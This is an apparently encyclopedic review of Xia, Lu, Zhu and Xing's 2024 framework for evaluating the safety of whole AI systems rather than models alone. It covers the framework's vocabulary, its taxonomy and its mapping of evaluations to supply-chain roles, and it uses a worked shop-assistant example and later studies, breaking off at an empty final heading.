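# The AI System Evaluation Framework of Xia, Lu, Zhu and Xing (2024)

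## The paper and its case for evaluating whole systems

The AI system evaluation framework is a proposal for testing the safety of products that contain artificial intelligence. AI developers and government testers mostly examine the trained model inside such a product by giving it a fixed set of questions and scoring the answers. Boming Xia, Qinghua Lu, Liming Zhu and Zhenchang Xing (2024) argue that this is too narrow and evaluators should also examine the finished product in the setting where people use it. They offer a shared vocabulary, a taxonomy of evaluations, and a map that links evaluations to stages of development and to the organisations involved.

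All four worked at Data61, the digital research arm of Australia's national science agency CSIRO, when they wrote the paper. Xia, the first and corresponding author, is now a research fellow at the University of Adelaide. The group posted a first version on 8 April 2024 as *Towards AI Safety: A Taxonomy for AI System Evaluation* and retitled it *An AI System Evaluation Framework for Advancing AI Safety* in May. The peer-reviewed version appeared in July on pages 74–78 of the proceedings of AIware, a new conference on AI-powered software held in Brazil. The paper is conceptual and includes no experiment or case study, so the evidence for its position has to come from other people's work, most of it later.

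### Models, systems and affordances

An AI model is the trained component that turns inputs into outputs. A large language model takes in text and produces more text. An AI system is the whole software product, which includes one or more models, data, a user interface, tools such as web search, and guardrails that restrict what the product accepts, produces or does. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that has run models including GPT-5.3 Instant.

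Environmental affordances are whatever the setting lets a system do or stops it from doing. Xia and colleagues give guardrails, access to tools and interaction with users as examples. If a shop connects its chatbot to the payments system, the chatbot can issue refunds, so a mistake that used to produce a confusing sentence now costs the shop money, even though the model hasn't changed.

Xia and colleagues draw here on *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing*, a report by Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues for the London safety organisation Apollo Research. Sharkey's team distinguish a system's absolute capabilities, everything it could do given any affordances at all, from its contextual capabilities, what it can do right now with the affordances it has. Reachable capabilities add to the contextual ones whatever the system could do with affordances it might obtain for itself.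 A language model that cannot add two six-digit numbers can still get the sum if it can browse to an online calculator. New affordances enlarge a system's contextual and reachable capabilities but not its absolute ones, so Sharkey's team want an audit whenever a developer proposes to extend a system's affordances.

They also chose systems rather than models as the target of audits, because a prompt or a database can change what a model can do. A model with no hacking skill of its own may gain some if its standing instructions include the manual for attack software. Their "system" consists of the model, its prompts and the databases it searches, and they treat interfaces as affordances. Xia, Lu, Zhu and Xing use a broader definition that counts interfaces as components of the system, to be tested like any other software.

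Another source was a 2024 post by Matei Zaharia and colleagues on the blog of Berkeley's AI research laboratory. It introduced the term "compound AI system", which the survey *Compound AI Systems Optimization* (2025) defines as a system that uses several interacting components to tackle tasks. According to a second survey, *From Standalone LLMs to Integrated Intelligence* (2025), Zaharia's group had noticed that developers were increasingly getting better performance by combining components than by using a language model alone. The framework extends this point about performance to safety, since a component that changes how well a product works can also change how it fails.

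### The argument

Xia and colleagues begin by observing that machine-learning researchers, software engineers and governance specialists use the same words to mean different things. Machine-learning researchers concentrate on models, software engineers on the quality of whole products, and governance specialists on risks to people and society. Machine-learning researchers use "validation" to mean scoring a newly trained model on reserved data, while software engineers use it to mean confirming that a product does what its users need. A regulator who reads that an assistant "passed validation" could easily assume that it had been tested with customers, when it had only been scored on reserved data.

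Xia et al. argue that model tests don't cover the rest of the product, so clearer words alone are not enough. Their example is a car that parks itself. Tests may show that its object-recognition model works well, but a safe car must also manoeuvre precisely and avoid obstacles, which takes more than that model.

Developers' internal evaluations also tend to leave out other organisations in the supply chain, including the company that deploys the product, which may be the only party that knows its customers and has access to its own records. Affordances also make evaluation harder, because tools and guardrails differ between deployments. For example, when a driver's hands leave the wheel of an autonomous car, a guardrail might issue a warning in one region and slow the car down in another. Someone who has tested the car in only the first region would know rather little about how it behaves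 in the second.

The case for system-level evaluation depends on the claim that even a thorough model test can't predict how the product will behave. A developer could reject this claim and still agree that the terms are muddled and that deployers ought to take part. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) state the claim most precisely in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*. They write deployed behaviour as B = f(M, S, C), where M is the model, S is everything wrapped around it (prompts, memory, search, interface, tools) and C is the context (users, task, oversight). Suppose two hospitals run the same model. One passes doctors' questions straight to it. The other makes it ask for the patient's history, medication and allergies before it recommends anything. The two products answer a question about drug interactions differently, but no test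 of M can detect the difference because M is the same in both.

The logic is sound, but it establishes only that S and C can matter, not how much. If their effects were tiny, a model's score would still be a good guide to the product, and the extra work of testing systems would achieve little.

### A worked example

Suppose a shop's customer-service assistant uses a language model that gets 2% of questions wrong. In one version of the product, a filter checks every answer and sends doubtful ones to staff. If the filter catches 90% of the wrong answers, customers receive a wrong answer 0.2% of the time (0.02 × 0.1 = 0.002).

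Another version has no filter, and its assistant handles whole tasks such as returning a parcel. Each task takes five steps, and each step independently fails 2% of the time. Because each step depends on the one before, the task succeeds only if all five do. The probability of that is 0.98⁵ ≈ 0.904, so the task fails 9.6% of the time. The two products contain the same model with the same score, but their failure rates differ by a factor of 48. If the filter checked every step and staff corrected whatever it caught, the five-step version would fail about 1% of the time.

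An evaluator can't work out either figure from the model score alone. The 0.2% also depends on how many of this particular model's errors the filter catches, and a filter that runs on a similar model may miss many of them. (The filter may also hold back correct answers, which the 0.2% doesn't count.) The 9.6% depends on the steps failing independently. If they always fail together, say because one corrupted customer record affects all five, the rate drops back to 2%. The shop would have to test the assembled assistant to find out which of these situations it is in.

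### Evidence from experiments

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, one of the main limits of current testing is that benchmark performance alone "does not reliably predict real-world behaviour". Several recent experiments help show how large this gap is.

In *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (August 2026), Encarnación, Behzad and colleagues compared GPT-5.3 Instant's responses on the public chat website with its responses through the API, the programming connection researchers use to run most benchmarks. They tested each route with web search on and off, asking 401 multiple-choice questions three times in each of the four conditions, for 4,812 responses. The questions came from BBQ, a test of social bias, and SafetyBench, a general safety test. They did not try to equalise the hidden instructions or moderation on the two routes, because they wanted to audit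 each as deployed.

| Accuracy | API | Chat website |
|---|---|---|
| BBQ, search off | 81.9% | 79.1% |
| BBQ, search on | 77.8% | 75.9% |
| SafetyBench, search off | 88.5% | 85.9% |
| SafetyBench, search on | 80.6% | 84.4% |

Search made the answers worse on both tests, although earlier work had reported gains from it. The differences between the website and the API were small, and on BBQ they were not statistically significant. On SafetyBench they were significant, with the API scoring higher than the website without search and lower with it. This reversal makes it hard to estimate a product's score by subtracting a few points from the model's score.

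Some of the variation was random, since in up to 21% of cases the three runs of a question did not all give the same answer. To check for this, Encarnación and colleagues measured how often answers differed between the website and the API, and how often they differed across repeated runs on the same route. Disagreement between the routes was 1.14 to 1.30 times the higher of the two within-route rates. With search on, only 4% of the web pages cited for a question appeared on both routes. The study covers one model family, two benchmarks and a single week, and the routes differ in several hidden ways at once, so the results can't be used to identify which component caused which difference. They support the claim that the surrounding product matters, with an effect of a few percentage points on multiple-choice accuracy.

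*Safe for Whom?* (Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues, December 2025) suggests that the user can make a larger difference to safety than the software. The study covered advice about health and money from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Professionals in the two fields wrote profiles of imaginary clients with low, medium and high vulnerability; the most vulnerable had several problems at once, such as debt, chronic illness and isolation. An AI judge then rated the safety of each answer from 1 to 7, once for a generic user and once with a client's profile in view. For highly vulnerable clients, the ratings of the same answers fell from 5 ("safe") to 3 ("somewhat unsafe") when the judge saw the profile.

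In a second experiment, the researchers added up to five personal facts to each question, as if users had explained their circumstances. Ratings for the most vulnerable clients rose to almost 4, still about a point below the rating that ignored who was asking. The sizes of these differences are uncertain, because Kempermann and colleagues did not check the AI judge against human experts, and they call the study exploratory. They also tested models' answers, not complete products. A chatbot that remembers earlier conversations might know enough about a client to do better, but someone would have to test that chatbot to find out.

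For agents, models that carry out long tasks by using tools, the reported effects of the surrounding software are larger and less consistent. This software, called a scaffold or harness, feeds the model information, runs its tools and controls when to retry. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on a set of programming tasks under a standard scaffold and 55.4% under Claude Code, Anthropic's own scaffold. But *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026), by the independent evaluation organisation METR, found that neither Claude Code nor OpenAI's Codex beat METR's default scaffolds in tests of how long a task Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 could manage. The choice of scaffold probably matters a good deal when one of them is poor and much less when both are competent. Both results also concern capability, and a scaffold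 that helps a model finish more work may not improve safety.

Vishwarupe and colleagues came closer to a safety question. They placed three models in four scaffolds and collected 180 transcripts. Coders who did not know which scaffold was in use rated each answer from 0 to 2 on how much it helped the user check it. A scaffold designed to encourage checking raised Claude Opus 4.7's score from 0.42 to 2.00, but GPT-4o scored 0.33 in all four scaffolds. So an evaluator cannot measure a safety component's benefit with one model and assume the same benefit with another. This is a stronger reason for testing the model and component together than any in the 2024 paper, though the samples are small, with about 15 transcripts for each pairing of model and scaffold.

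### The comparability objection

Model results still have a practical advantage. A developer can test a model once, and every company that builds on it can reuse the result. A finding about one shop's assistant, with that shop's prompts, records and customers, may not apply to any other system. Vishwarupe and colleagues state the objection that if every deployment is unique, evaluators can no longer compare laboratories with one another. Google researchers raise a related worry in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026). They compare crediting a model with its scaffold's work to concluding that a person becomes more intelligent by picking up a calculator, and they add that a system with internet access can no longer be tested for what it remembers. They still favour evaluating whole systems, partly because companies often do not disclose the components and outsiders may be unable to separate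 them.

Xia and colleagues can reply that they never proposed to drop model evaluation. It remains a layer of their framework, beneath system evaluation, and their capability evaluation uses it directly. The evaluator examines how tools, guardrails and users change what the system can do compared with the model alone. A company could therefore reuse the developer's results and test only what it has added. This answers the charge of waste but helps less with comparing systems, because results from two companies that add different things are still hard to compare.

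How much is lost depends on how comparable model results were to begin with, and for agents the answer is discouraging. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, analysed 30,859 attempts at tasks from 22 benchmarks and estimated how far the rankings reflect lasting differences, on a scale from 0 to 1. Rankings of fixed pairs of model and scaffold scored between 0.935 and 0.994. Rankings of the underlying models scored between 0.148 and 0.841, depending on the benchmark. More tasks help only a little. As their number grows, the reliability of a model ranking on one benchmark approaches

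V(model) / [V(model) + V(model × scaffold) / n]

where V(model) is the variance due to the models themselves, V(model × scaffold) the variance due to some models suiting some scaffolds better, and n the number of scaffolds. Tasks have dropped out of the expression, so an evaluator who wants to rank models has to try more scaffolds. Hardy and colleagues calculate that even infinitely many similar tasks would raise reliability by no more than about 0.10.

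That reverses part of the objection, since complete agent systems are easier to rank than the models inside them. But the rankings come from shared benchmark tasks, and a shop wants to know how a system performs with its own customers. As a remedy, Vishwarupe and colleagues suggest testing every model inside the same scaffold. This has a similar drawback, because it makes results comparable by holding constant what varies between real products.

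## The shared vocabulary and the taxonomy of evaluations

The framework covers both models and systems, so its vocabulary has to apply to both. Xia and colleagues define twelve terms, drawing on sources that include the international standard for AI terminology, AI risk guidance from the US standards agency NIST, and a software engineering guide from the IEEE Computer Society.

### The twelve terms

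Two of the terms classify AI by the range of tasks it can perform. Narrow AI performs a specific task or set of tasks, such as recognising parking spaces. General AI can handle a wide range of tasks, including some that its developers didn't intend. The term doesn't imply human-level intelligence. The language model in the shop's assistant counts as General AI because it can also do unrelated tasks, such as writing a poem.

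Evaluation is the umbrella term for any assessment of a model or system against specific criteria, whether or not the evaluator runs it. Reading the code that issues refunds is an evaluation, and so is sending the assistant a thousand invented complaints.

Model evaluation and system evaluation assess different objects. Both include capability evaluation, benchmarking, testing, verification and validation, but only system evaluation includes risk and impact assessment. Capability evaluation means assessing everything a General AI model or system can do, including unplanned and dangerous abilities. Limiting it to General AI is questionable, since the paper's introduction names "highly capable Narrow AI" as a safety concern. For example, a model that proposes new medicines might also be able to propose poisons. Xia and colleagues could reply that such a model is General AI because it handles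 unintended tasks, but few chemists would use the term that way.

Benchmarking compares a model or system with predefined standards or reference tasks, using public datasets and metrics called benchmarks. Testing runs the model or system on selected test cases, each specifying the inputs, the procedure and the expected outcome. The cases may include red teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour. A benchmark could help the shop choose among six language models, but the shop would have to write its own test cases to learn whether its assistant will refund a worn pair of shoes.

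Verification confirms that a product meets its specified requirements, and validation confirms that it meets its users' needs. Suppose the shop requires staff to approve any refund above €100. An evaluator could verify this by reading the code or by requesting a refund of €101. To validate the assistant, the evaluator would find out whether customers can get their money back without giving up halfway. If most of the shop's goods cost more than €100, the assistant could pass verification and fail validation, because most refunds would have to wait for staff approval.

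Risk assessment estimates the likelihood and severity of a harmful event, such as a wrongly refused refund. Impact assessment deals with wider and longer-term effects on people and society. For example, if the shop closes its telephone line because the assistant works so well, impact assessment would cover the effect on customers who struggle to type.

### Accuracy and correctness

Machine-learning researchers usually use "accuracy" to mean the share of answers a model gets right. Xia and colleagues widen it to mean how faithfully a model or system completes its task. They reserve "correctness" for whether the whole system performs its specified functions and meets users' expectations. In their example, a translation model has to produce a faithful translation, while the translation software also has to operate properly. Similarly, if the shop's model accurately classified a parcel as eligible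 for return but the assistant printed the label with an old address, the system would be incorrect even though the model was accurate.

This distinction is useful, but the meanings of the two words vary. In the part of the taxonomy on data, "accuracy" has a third meaning, that records reflect the real world without errors. In the software-quality standard ISO/IEC 25010, which the paper also refers to, ISO/IEC (2023) define functional correctness as a product's ability to give accurate results to its intended users, which makes accuracy part of correctness. A team that uses both documents would have to say which meaning it intends.

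The line between model and system evaluation can also be hard to apply. A follow-up paper, *Evaluation-Driven Development of LLM Agents* (Xia, Lu and colleagues, 2024), classified 134 academic studies of how to evaluate agents. It put 89 at the model level, 29 at the system level and 16 at both. Among 27 tools and other practitioner sources, 4 dealt with models alone, 8 with systems alone and 15 with both. The review reports exactly the same counts elsewhere for whether a source relies on overall scores, examines intermediate steps or does both, so it seems to have used one classification for both questions. If so, a study that ran a complete agent but reported only its success rate may have been counted as model-level, and the apparent neglect of system evaluation would partly result from how the sources were classified.

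### The branches of the taxonomy

The taxonomy has a component level and a system level. At each level, Xia and colleagues match the object being evaluated with the qualities to assess and, in most cases, a method. The last column shows where the parts of the shop's assistant fit.

| Object | Qualities to assess | Method | In the shop's assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Component level** | | | |
| Non-AI parts | Proper functioning | Unit tests | Chat window, link to payments |
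| Data | General quality, fairness, privacy | Data checks, fairness metrics, legal compliance | Customer records, returns policy |
| Narrow AI model | Quality/risk | Model evaluation | Filter, if it is a small trained classifier |
| | Accuracy | Testing | |
| General AI model | Quality/risk | Benchmarking | Language model |
| | Accuracy | Benchmarking, then testing | |
| | Capability | Benchmarking, then red teaming | |
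| Guardrails | Four inherent attributes | None specified | Filter, €100 refund limit |
| **System level** | | | |
| Narrow AI system | Quality/risk | System evaluation | None; a self-parking car would go here |
| | Accuracy/correctness | Testing | |
| General AI system | Quality/risk | Benchmarking | The whole assistant |
| | Accuracy/correctness | Testing and benchmarking | |
| | Capability | Benchmarking and red teaming | |

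Unit tests, long used on ordinary software, check one piece of code by itself. For data, Xia and colleagues list four aspects of general quality: accuracy, completeness, consistency and timeliness. They seem to have training data mainly in mind, since they define completeness as covering the features a model needs for training. The shop does no training, but its assistant looks up records when a customer writes, so timeliness probably matters most. Even an excellent model will give wrong answers from last year's returns policy. The fairness check uses group metrics, which could show whether the assistant refuses refunds more often to one set of customers, and individual metrics, which could show whether it treats similar customers alike.

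A Narrow AI model has a defined job, so an evaluator can compare its outputs with expected ones. The paper's suggested metrics include precision, recall and the F1 score, and the shop's filter shows how they work. Suppose the language model gives 200 wrong answers to 10,000 questions. The filter stops 180 of them and also holds back 420 good answers. Its recall, the share of wrong answers it catches, is 180/200 = 0.90. Its precision, the share of held answers that really are wrong, is 180/600 = 0.30. The F1 score combines the two:

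F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.30 × 0.90 / 1.20 = 0.45

A shop that measured only recall would rate this filter highly, even though its staff would have to read 600 answers to find 180 mistakes.

Quality evaluation measures how robust, secure or fair a model is, and risk evaluation examines how a weakness in one of these attributes could lead to harm. For General AI models, Xia and colleagues add adaptability, transparency and interoperability, along with risks such as copyright infringement from the training data. Since nobody can list every task such a model might be given, they start with public benchmarks. For example, GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, can provide a baseline for accuracy. The evaluator then chooses tests that include unusual cases. Capability evaluation covers broader abilities such as reasoning and learning. It also starts with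 benchmarks, followed by red teaming.

At the system level, the list of qualities also includes usability, interoperability and maintainability, and test cases run through the whole product. General AI systems also undergo a capability evaluation. For the shop, this would mean checking what the assistant can do with access to payments that its language model could not do alone.

### Guardrails, prompts and people

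Guardrails may be part of a model's training or sit outside the model, and Xia and colleagues put more weight on the external kind. They assess four attributes:

- **Generalisability:** the guardrail works across different models, systems and contexts.
- **Customisability:** a deployer can adjust it to local needs, as with the car that warns in one region and slows down in another.
- **Interpretability:** people can understand it.
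- **Standards alignment:** it follows safety, ethical and legal standards.

Xia and colleagues include interpretability partly because they expect people to trust a system more when they understand its safety measures. Three of the four authors also worked on a related design guide, *A Reference Architecture for Designing Foundation Model based Systems* (Lu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023). The guide lists generalisability, customisability and interpretability too, but has performance and portability in place of standards alignment. It also divides guardrails by whether they act on the user's request, on intermediate steps or on the final answer. The shop's filter acts on the final answer, and its refund limit acts on an intermediate step.

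Two parts of the assistant have no obvious place in the taxonomy: the prompt that tells the model how to treat customers, and the staff who correct the answers that the filter holds back. Without those staff, the filter would only delay mistakes. A similar gap appears in a real system. Lu and colleagues describe a chatbot of their own that uses GPT-4 to help scientists assess the risks of AI projects. It refuses questions on other subjects and searches three local collections of material, and a human expert can review and edit its answers. The web interface, the data, GPT-4 and the refusal mechanism each match a branch at the component level, but the expert doesn't. The closest match is "user interactions" at the system level, though an expert who corrects answers isn't really a user. The follow-up on agents partly fills this gap, since Xia and colleagues there include prompts, memory, plans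 and workflows in system-level evaluation, and recommend human reviewers where the stakes are high.

### Comparison with the three layers of Weidinger and colleagues

An earlier scheme from Google DeepMind gives people a more prominent place. In *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*, Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues (2023) propose three layers of evaluation. The capability layer covers the AI system and its technical parts, including training data and filters. The human interaction layer covers what happens when people use the system, and the systemic impact layer covers its effects on society, the economy and the environment. In their example of misinformation, evaluators can measure how often a system produces false statements, study whether users believe them, and look for effects on public trust in the media. Evaluators can work on all three layers at once.

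The two schemes use "system" differently. For Weidinger and colleagues, an AI system is a trained model, perhaps with input and output filters, that is ready to be integrated into a product, while for Xia and colleagues it is the product itself. The shop's language model and filter would therefore be a system under the first definition even before the shop connected them to its records or payments. A report that an "AI system" had passed its safety evaluation could refer to either the model, with any filters, or the whole product, and the 2024 vocabulary was supposed to remove this sort of confusion.

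Most of the 2024 taxonomy falls within the capability layer. It also lists usability and user interactions, which extend into the human interaction layer, but suggests no method for studying real customers. The systemic layer corresponds to impact assessment, which Xia and colleagues define and include in system evaluation but give no branch in the taxonomy. Their scheme is more useful for deciding which parts of a system a software team should examine, while that of Weidinger and colleagues is more useful for finding out whether anyone is harmed. However, Weidinger and colleagues surveyed the evaluations known to them by October 2023 and found few at either of the two outer layers.

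Weidinger and colleagues also question component-by-component assessment. Their approach comes from system safety, a branch of engineering that studies how accidents arise from interactions. Older methods assessed how each part might fail and treated the sum as an assessment of the whole, which they consider unsuitable where software and people interact freely. Xia and colleagues avoid this mistake in principle by adding a system level, but how well they avoid it depends on how that level deals with the connections between parts.

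### Where the definitions and the taxonomy disagree

The vocabulary is meant to standardize how terms are used, but in four places it is inconsistent, or at least not obviously consistent.

The table of terms defines benchmarks as public datasets and metrics, but the section on General AI systems gives the EU AI Act and ISO/IEC 25010 as examples of recognised benchmarks, and neither is a dataset. The ISO standard is a model of product quality with nine characteristics, for which users have to set their own measures. The Act is a law, and the text on the European Commission's *Article 15* page directs the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks for high-risk systems, which implies that suitable ones may still be missing. A year after the framework appeared, Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) offered their analysis in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence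 Act* as a contribution to the ongoing development of these benchmarks.

Read charitably, Xia and colleagues use "benchmark" here in the wider engineering sense of a yardstick. Their definition of benchmarking mentions "predefined standards", and ISO/IEC (2017), in a standard on the performance of IT projects, describe benchmarking as comparing things with each other or against a benchmark. A law can also be the starting point for benchmarks in the narrow sense. Guldimann, Spiridonov and colleagues (2024), in *COMPL-AI Framework*, translated the Act's duties into technical requirements, matched these with existing benchmarks and ran them on 12 language models. They could not do this for every duty. For example, the Act requires "appropriate" explainability, but they found no suitable tool to measure it and no clear statement of how much would be enough. Their suite also tests models, so the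 shop could not use it to check whether its assistant complies. The framework's own term "verification" better describes checking a product against legal requirements.

The definition of model evaluation leaves out risk assessment, yet the taxonomy includes assessing models for "quality/risk". The omission may be deliberate, because risk assessment, as defined, requires the likelihood and consequences of harm, and both depend on where people use the model. At the model level, an evaluator can only look for weaknesses that might cause harm somewhere. For example, a language model that misreads dates poses little risk if it writes birthday cards but a large risk if it schedules medication. If the omission is deliberate, the definitions fit the paper's main argument rather well. But Xia and colleagues don't explain this, and "model weakness" would have been a clearer label than "risk".

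Guardrails present a more practical difficulty because Xia and colleagues explicitly focus on a guardrail's inherent characteristics rather than its effectiveness. A filter could be adjustable, easy to understand and in line with every standard, yet miss half the wrong answers. According to *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (2026), guardrails rarely guarantee safety, and most need continuing adversarial evaluation to stay effective.

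This omission can reasonably be defended, because how well a guardrail works depends on the model it guards, as Vishwarupe and colleagues' experiment with scaffolds suggests, so examining the guardrail alone can't fully measure it. The taxonomy also leaves room to measure it elsewhere. If the shop's filter is a trained classifier, the branch for Narrow AI models covers its precision and recall, and the capability evaluation of the whole system includes the effect of guardrails. Even generalisability, as Xia and colleagues describe it, means that a guardrail remains effective in varied conditions. But the €100 limit is a plain rule with no model behind it, and an evaluator who used only the guardrail branch might never try to get around it. The branch should at least have included a reference to the system-level evaluation.

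The most serious gap is the integration of AI and non-AI components, which Xia and colleagues call critical but place outside the paper's scope because their taxonomy contrasts models with systems. Yet the case for evaluating systems rests largely on the claim that sound parts can fail in combination. In *Are LLMs Correctly Integrated into Software Systems?*, Shao, Huang and colleagues (2024) studied this kind of failure. They counted a failure as one of integration only if developers could reduce it by changing how the components interact, without retraining the model or repairing outside software. In 100 open-source applications that combined a language model with a searchable database, they found 546 defects of 18 types, and 77 of the applications had more than three types.

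Some of these defects would be familiar to the shop. In 26 applications, the model's output did not fit the format the rest of the software needed, and 77 applications gave the model prompts with unclear context. One workplace chatbot retrieved the right meeting invitation but told the user about agenda items that were not in it. Shao and colleagues say clearer instructions would make this fault less frequent. The sample dates from May 2024 and includes many young projects, so the rates may be lower in today's commercial products. The problem persists, however. *LIDL* (2026), which presents a method for locating such defects, also describes them as arising from interactions between code and model, and its categories include tool calls with the wrong parameters.

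Xia and colleagues may have meant only to leave out integration testing as a separate stage, since they say that system-level evaluation must analyse how components interact. Software engineers traditionally test single units, then the connections between them, then the complete system. A test of the whole assistant would show that a return had failed, but it might not show whether the model chose the wrong parcel, the database supplied an old address or the payments link rejected the request. To fix the problem, the shop would need to know which of these had happened. In the follow-up, the group similarly argued that an agent's overall success rate does not show the intermediate steps at which failures occur.

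Xia and colleagues omit integration, but an evaluator who followed their advice to assess a General AI system against ISO/IEC 25010 would have to examine it. The 2023 edition of the standard added safety to its quality characteristics, with "safe integration" as one of the components. arc42's *Safe integration*, an entry in a reference work on software quality, explains this as a product's ability to remain safe during and after its integration with other components.

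## Who should evaluate what, and when

If the shop bought its customer-service assistant from a software company instead of building it, it could try out the finished product, but it couldn't inspect the data the language model learned from or repeat the software company's tests of the filter. The third part of *An AI System Evaluation Framework for Advancing AI Safety* therefore maps evaluations to the stages of a system's life and to the organisations in its supply chain.

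### The six roles

Xia, Lu, Zhu and Xing sort the parties into six roles. They base the definitions of producer, provider and partner on ISO/IEC 22989, the international standard for AI terminology, and cite no source for the other three.

| Role | Definition | Source cited | In the shop example |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI producer | Designs, develops, tests and supplies AI technologies, including models and components | ISO/IEC 22989 | The company that trained the language model |
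| AI provider | Offers AI-driven products, services or platforms | ISO/IEC 22989 | The software company that sells the assistant |
| AI partner | Offers related services, such as integration, data, evaluation or auditing | ISO/IEC 22989 | A contractor that connects the assistant to payments |
| AI deployer | Makes a system or its outputs available to people inside or outside the organisation | None | The shop |
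| AI user | Uses or relies on a system; may be an organisation, a person or another system | None | Customers |
| Affected entity | Experiences the effects of a system's decisions or behaviour | None | A supplier that the shop charges for goods returned as faulty |

One organisation can fill several roles. A laboratory that trains a model and runs its own chat website is both producer and provider, and Xia and colleagues note that an organisation using AI is sometimes also the deployer.

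Some of the roles without a cited source have counterparts in law. The scope article of the European Union's AI Act lists deployers and affected persons separately. But the Act's "providers" include companies that put general-purpose models on the market, so the company behind the shop's language model would be a provider under the Act and a producer in the framework. If a contract made "the provider" responsible for safety testing, that company and the one the framework calls the provider could each reasonably think it meant the other.

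### What the authors adapt from NIST

The mapping adapts the AI Risk Management Framework, which NIST published in 2023. NIST's Appendix A divides the work into design, development, deployment, and operation and monitoring, with testing tasks for each. During design, evaluators check assumptions about where and how people will use the system. During development, they validate the model. During deployment, they validate the whole system and look at user experience and legal compliance. Once the system is running, they monitor it, track incidents and deal with complaints.

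NIST assigns these tasks mostly to kinds of people, such as data scientists, product managers and experts in human factors, whereas Xia and colleagues assign evaluations to organisations. This is better for anyone trying to hold a supply chain to account, because a job title doesn't show which company has to do the work. The producer, the software company and the contractor may all employ data scientists, and each company could assume that another had checked the refund limit. The Center for Inclusive Change had similarly proposed splitting stages between a system's developer and its buyer in a public comment on a draft of the NIST framework.

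NIST is clearer about independence and recommends, as a best practice, separating the people who build and use a model from those who verify and validate it. Xia and colleagues count outside evaluators and auditors among the partners, but their definitions don't require a producer to hire one. They present the assignments in a supply chain diagram and don't argue for each one.

### The assistant, stage by stage

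The next table applies NIST's testing tasks to the shop. The third column is this report's inference from the role definitions; Xia and colleagues do not make these assignments.

| Stage | Testing task | Who would hold the evidence | What the producer's model tests would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Check assumptions about the setting | The shop | Most goods cost over €100, so most refunds would wait for staff |
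| Development | Validate the model | The producer | Little, though the other companies see only what it discloses |
| Deployment | Validate the assembled system | The software company and the contractor | The payments link rejects the model's requests |
| Operation | Monitor, track incidents, handle complaints | The shop, and the customers and suppliers who complain | The returns policy changes and the assistant keeps applying the old one |

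In *AI Safety Evaluations Need to Consider Cascading Effects*, Neumann and Singh criticise evaluators for leaving such gaps by focusing on foundation models (large general-purpose models) or single components.

Having each company test its own part would help, but it would leave much about the combined system unknown. Suppose the producer certifies that the model has a 2% error rate, and the software company certifies that its filter catches 90% of wrong answers, measured on a different model's mistakes. The filter might catch all of this model's mistakes or none of them, so even if the shop's customers ask the same sort of questions as in the tests, we can conclude only that they receive a wrong answer between 0% and 2% of the time. To narrow that range, somebody has to run the model and the filter together on the shop's own questions, so a good mapping has to include who is responsible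 for that test.

Xia and colleagues acknowledge that their taxonomy doesn't fully address how model-level evaluations interact with system-level ones, or how general evaluations interact with context-specific ones. The mapping lays the groundwork for an integrated evaluation framework, which they say is "beyond this paper's scope".

### From a map to a procedure

In November 2024, Xia, Lu, Zhu, Xing and two colleagues proposed a procedure for agents in *An Evaluation-Driven Approach to Designing LLM Agents*, which they have since expanded and retitled *Evaluation-Driven Development of LLM Agents*. The procedure draws on test-driven development, in which programmers write the tests before the code. Ordinary tests rely on detailed requirements, but people give agents broad goals. An agent's behaviour can also change after release without any change to its code or model, for example because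 it has stored new information in its memory.

The group began with a literature review, searching five academic databases and Google in June 2024 for work published since 2022. Two authors screened the results independently, and the group ended up with 134 academic sources and 27 tools and other practitioner sources. Besides the academic focus on models, they found that evaluators rarely follow a system through its whole life, rely too heavily on overall scores, seldom adapt their tests to new evidence and make too little use of human judgement.

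The resulting process model has four steps:

1. **Define the evaluation plan.** Evaluators work from what users want, what law and policy require, and how the agent is built. The revised version adds a ranking of scenarios by the severity of a failure, the sensitivity of the field and the amount of risk that those involved will accept. Evaluators reason forwards from a possible fault to its consequences, and backwards from the harm to the error rate they can allow in each part.
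2. **Develop test cases.** They start with public benchmarks and add cases from documents about the field, from experts and, where real examples are scarce, from a language model. Some cases have a correct answer fixed in advance. Others, such as whether the assistant dealt fairly with an angry customer, need a human or AI judge.
3. **Evaluate before and after release.** At both points they examine the final result and also intermediate products, such as the agent's plan, the documents it retrieved and the output of its tools. AI evaluators handle routine judgements and pass ambiguous or high-risk ones to people.
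4. **Analyse and improve.** Some changes happen while the agent is running, as when it switches to another tool because the usual one keeps failing. Developers make larger changes later, to the guardrails, the data retrieval or the model itself. Xia and colleagues warn that too many live adjustments can make an agent unstable.

To illustrate the backward reasoning in the first step, suppose the shop's assistant issues 5,000 refunds a month and the shop will tolerate ten mistakes, or 0.2%. If a refund takes five steps that fail independently, each step can fail only about 0.04% of the time, because 1 − 0.9996⁵ ≈ 0.002. The shop can therefore work out, before it builds anything, that a model that gets 2% of steps wrong is at 50 times that limit and isn't good enough without a filter.

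Evaluation results also go into a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe under stated conditions. Records from live use become new test cases, so a refund that went wrong in March would be part of the tests in April.

The group's reference architecture is a blueprint for software that supports this procedure. Its supply chain layer covers planning, collecting data, choosing and evaluating a model, and then building and evaluating the system. The agent layer contains the running agent, including its memory, planning and guardrails. In the operation layer, developers record what the agent does, evaluate it, and use the results to adjust or redesign the agent.

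This fills several gaps in the 2024 framework. The evaluation plan covers how effective guardrails are, which the taxonomy had set aside, and checks on intermediate products can help the shop find out why a return failed. Evaluation also continues after release. But the supply chain layer, despite its name, consists of steps, not organisations. Of the six roles, only users appear in the architecture, so Xia and colleagues explain when to evaluate much more fully than who should do it.

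### Evidence for the procedure

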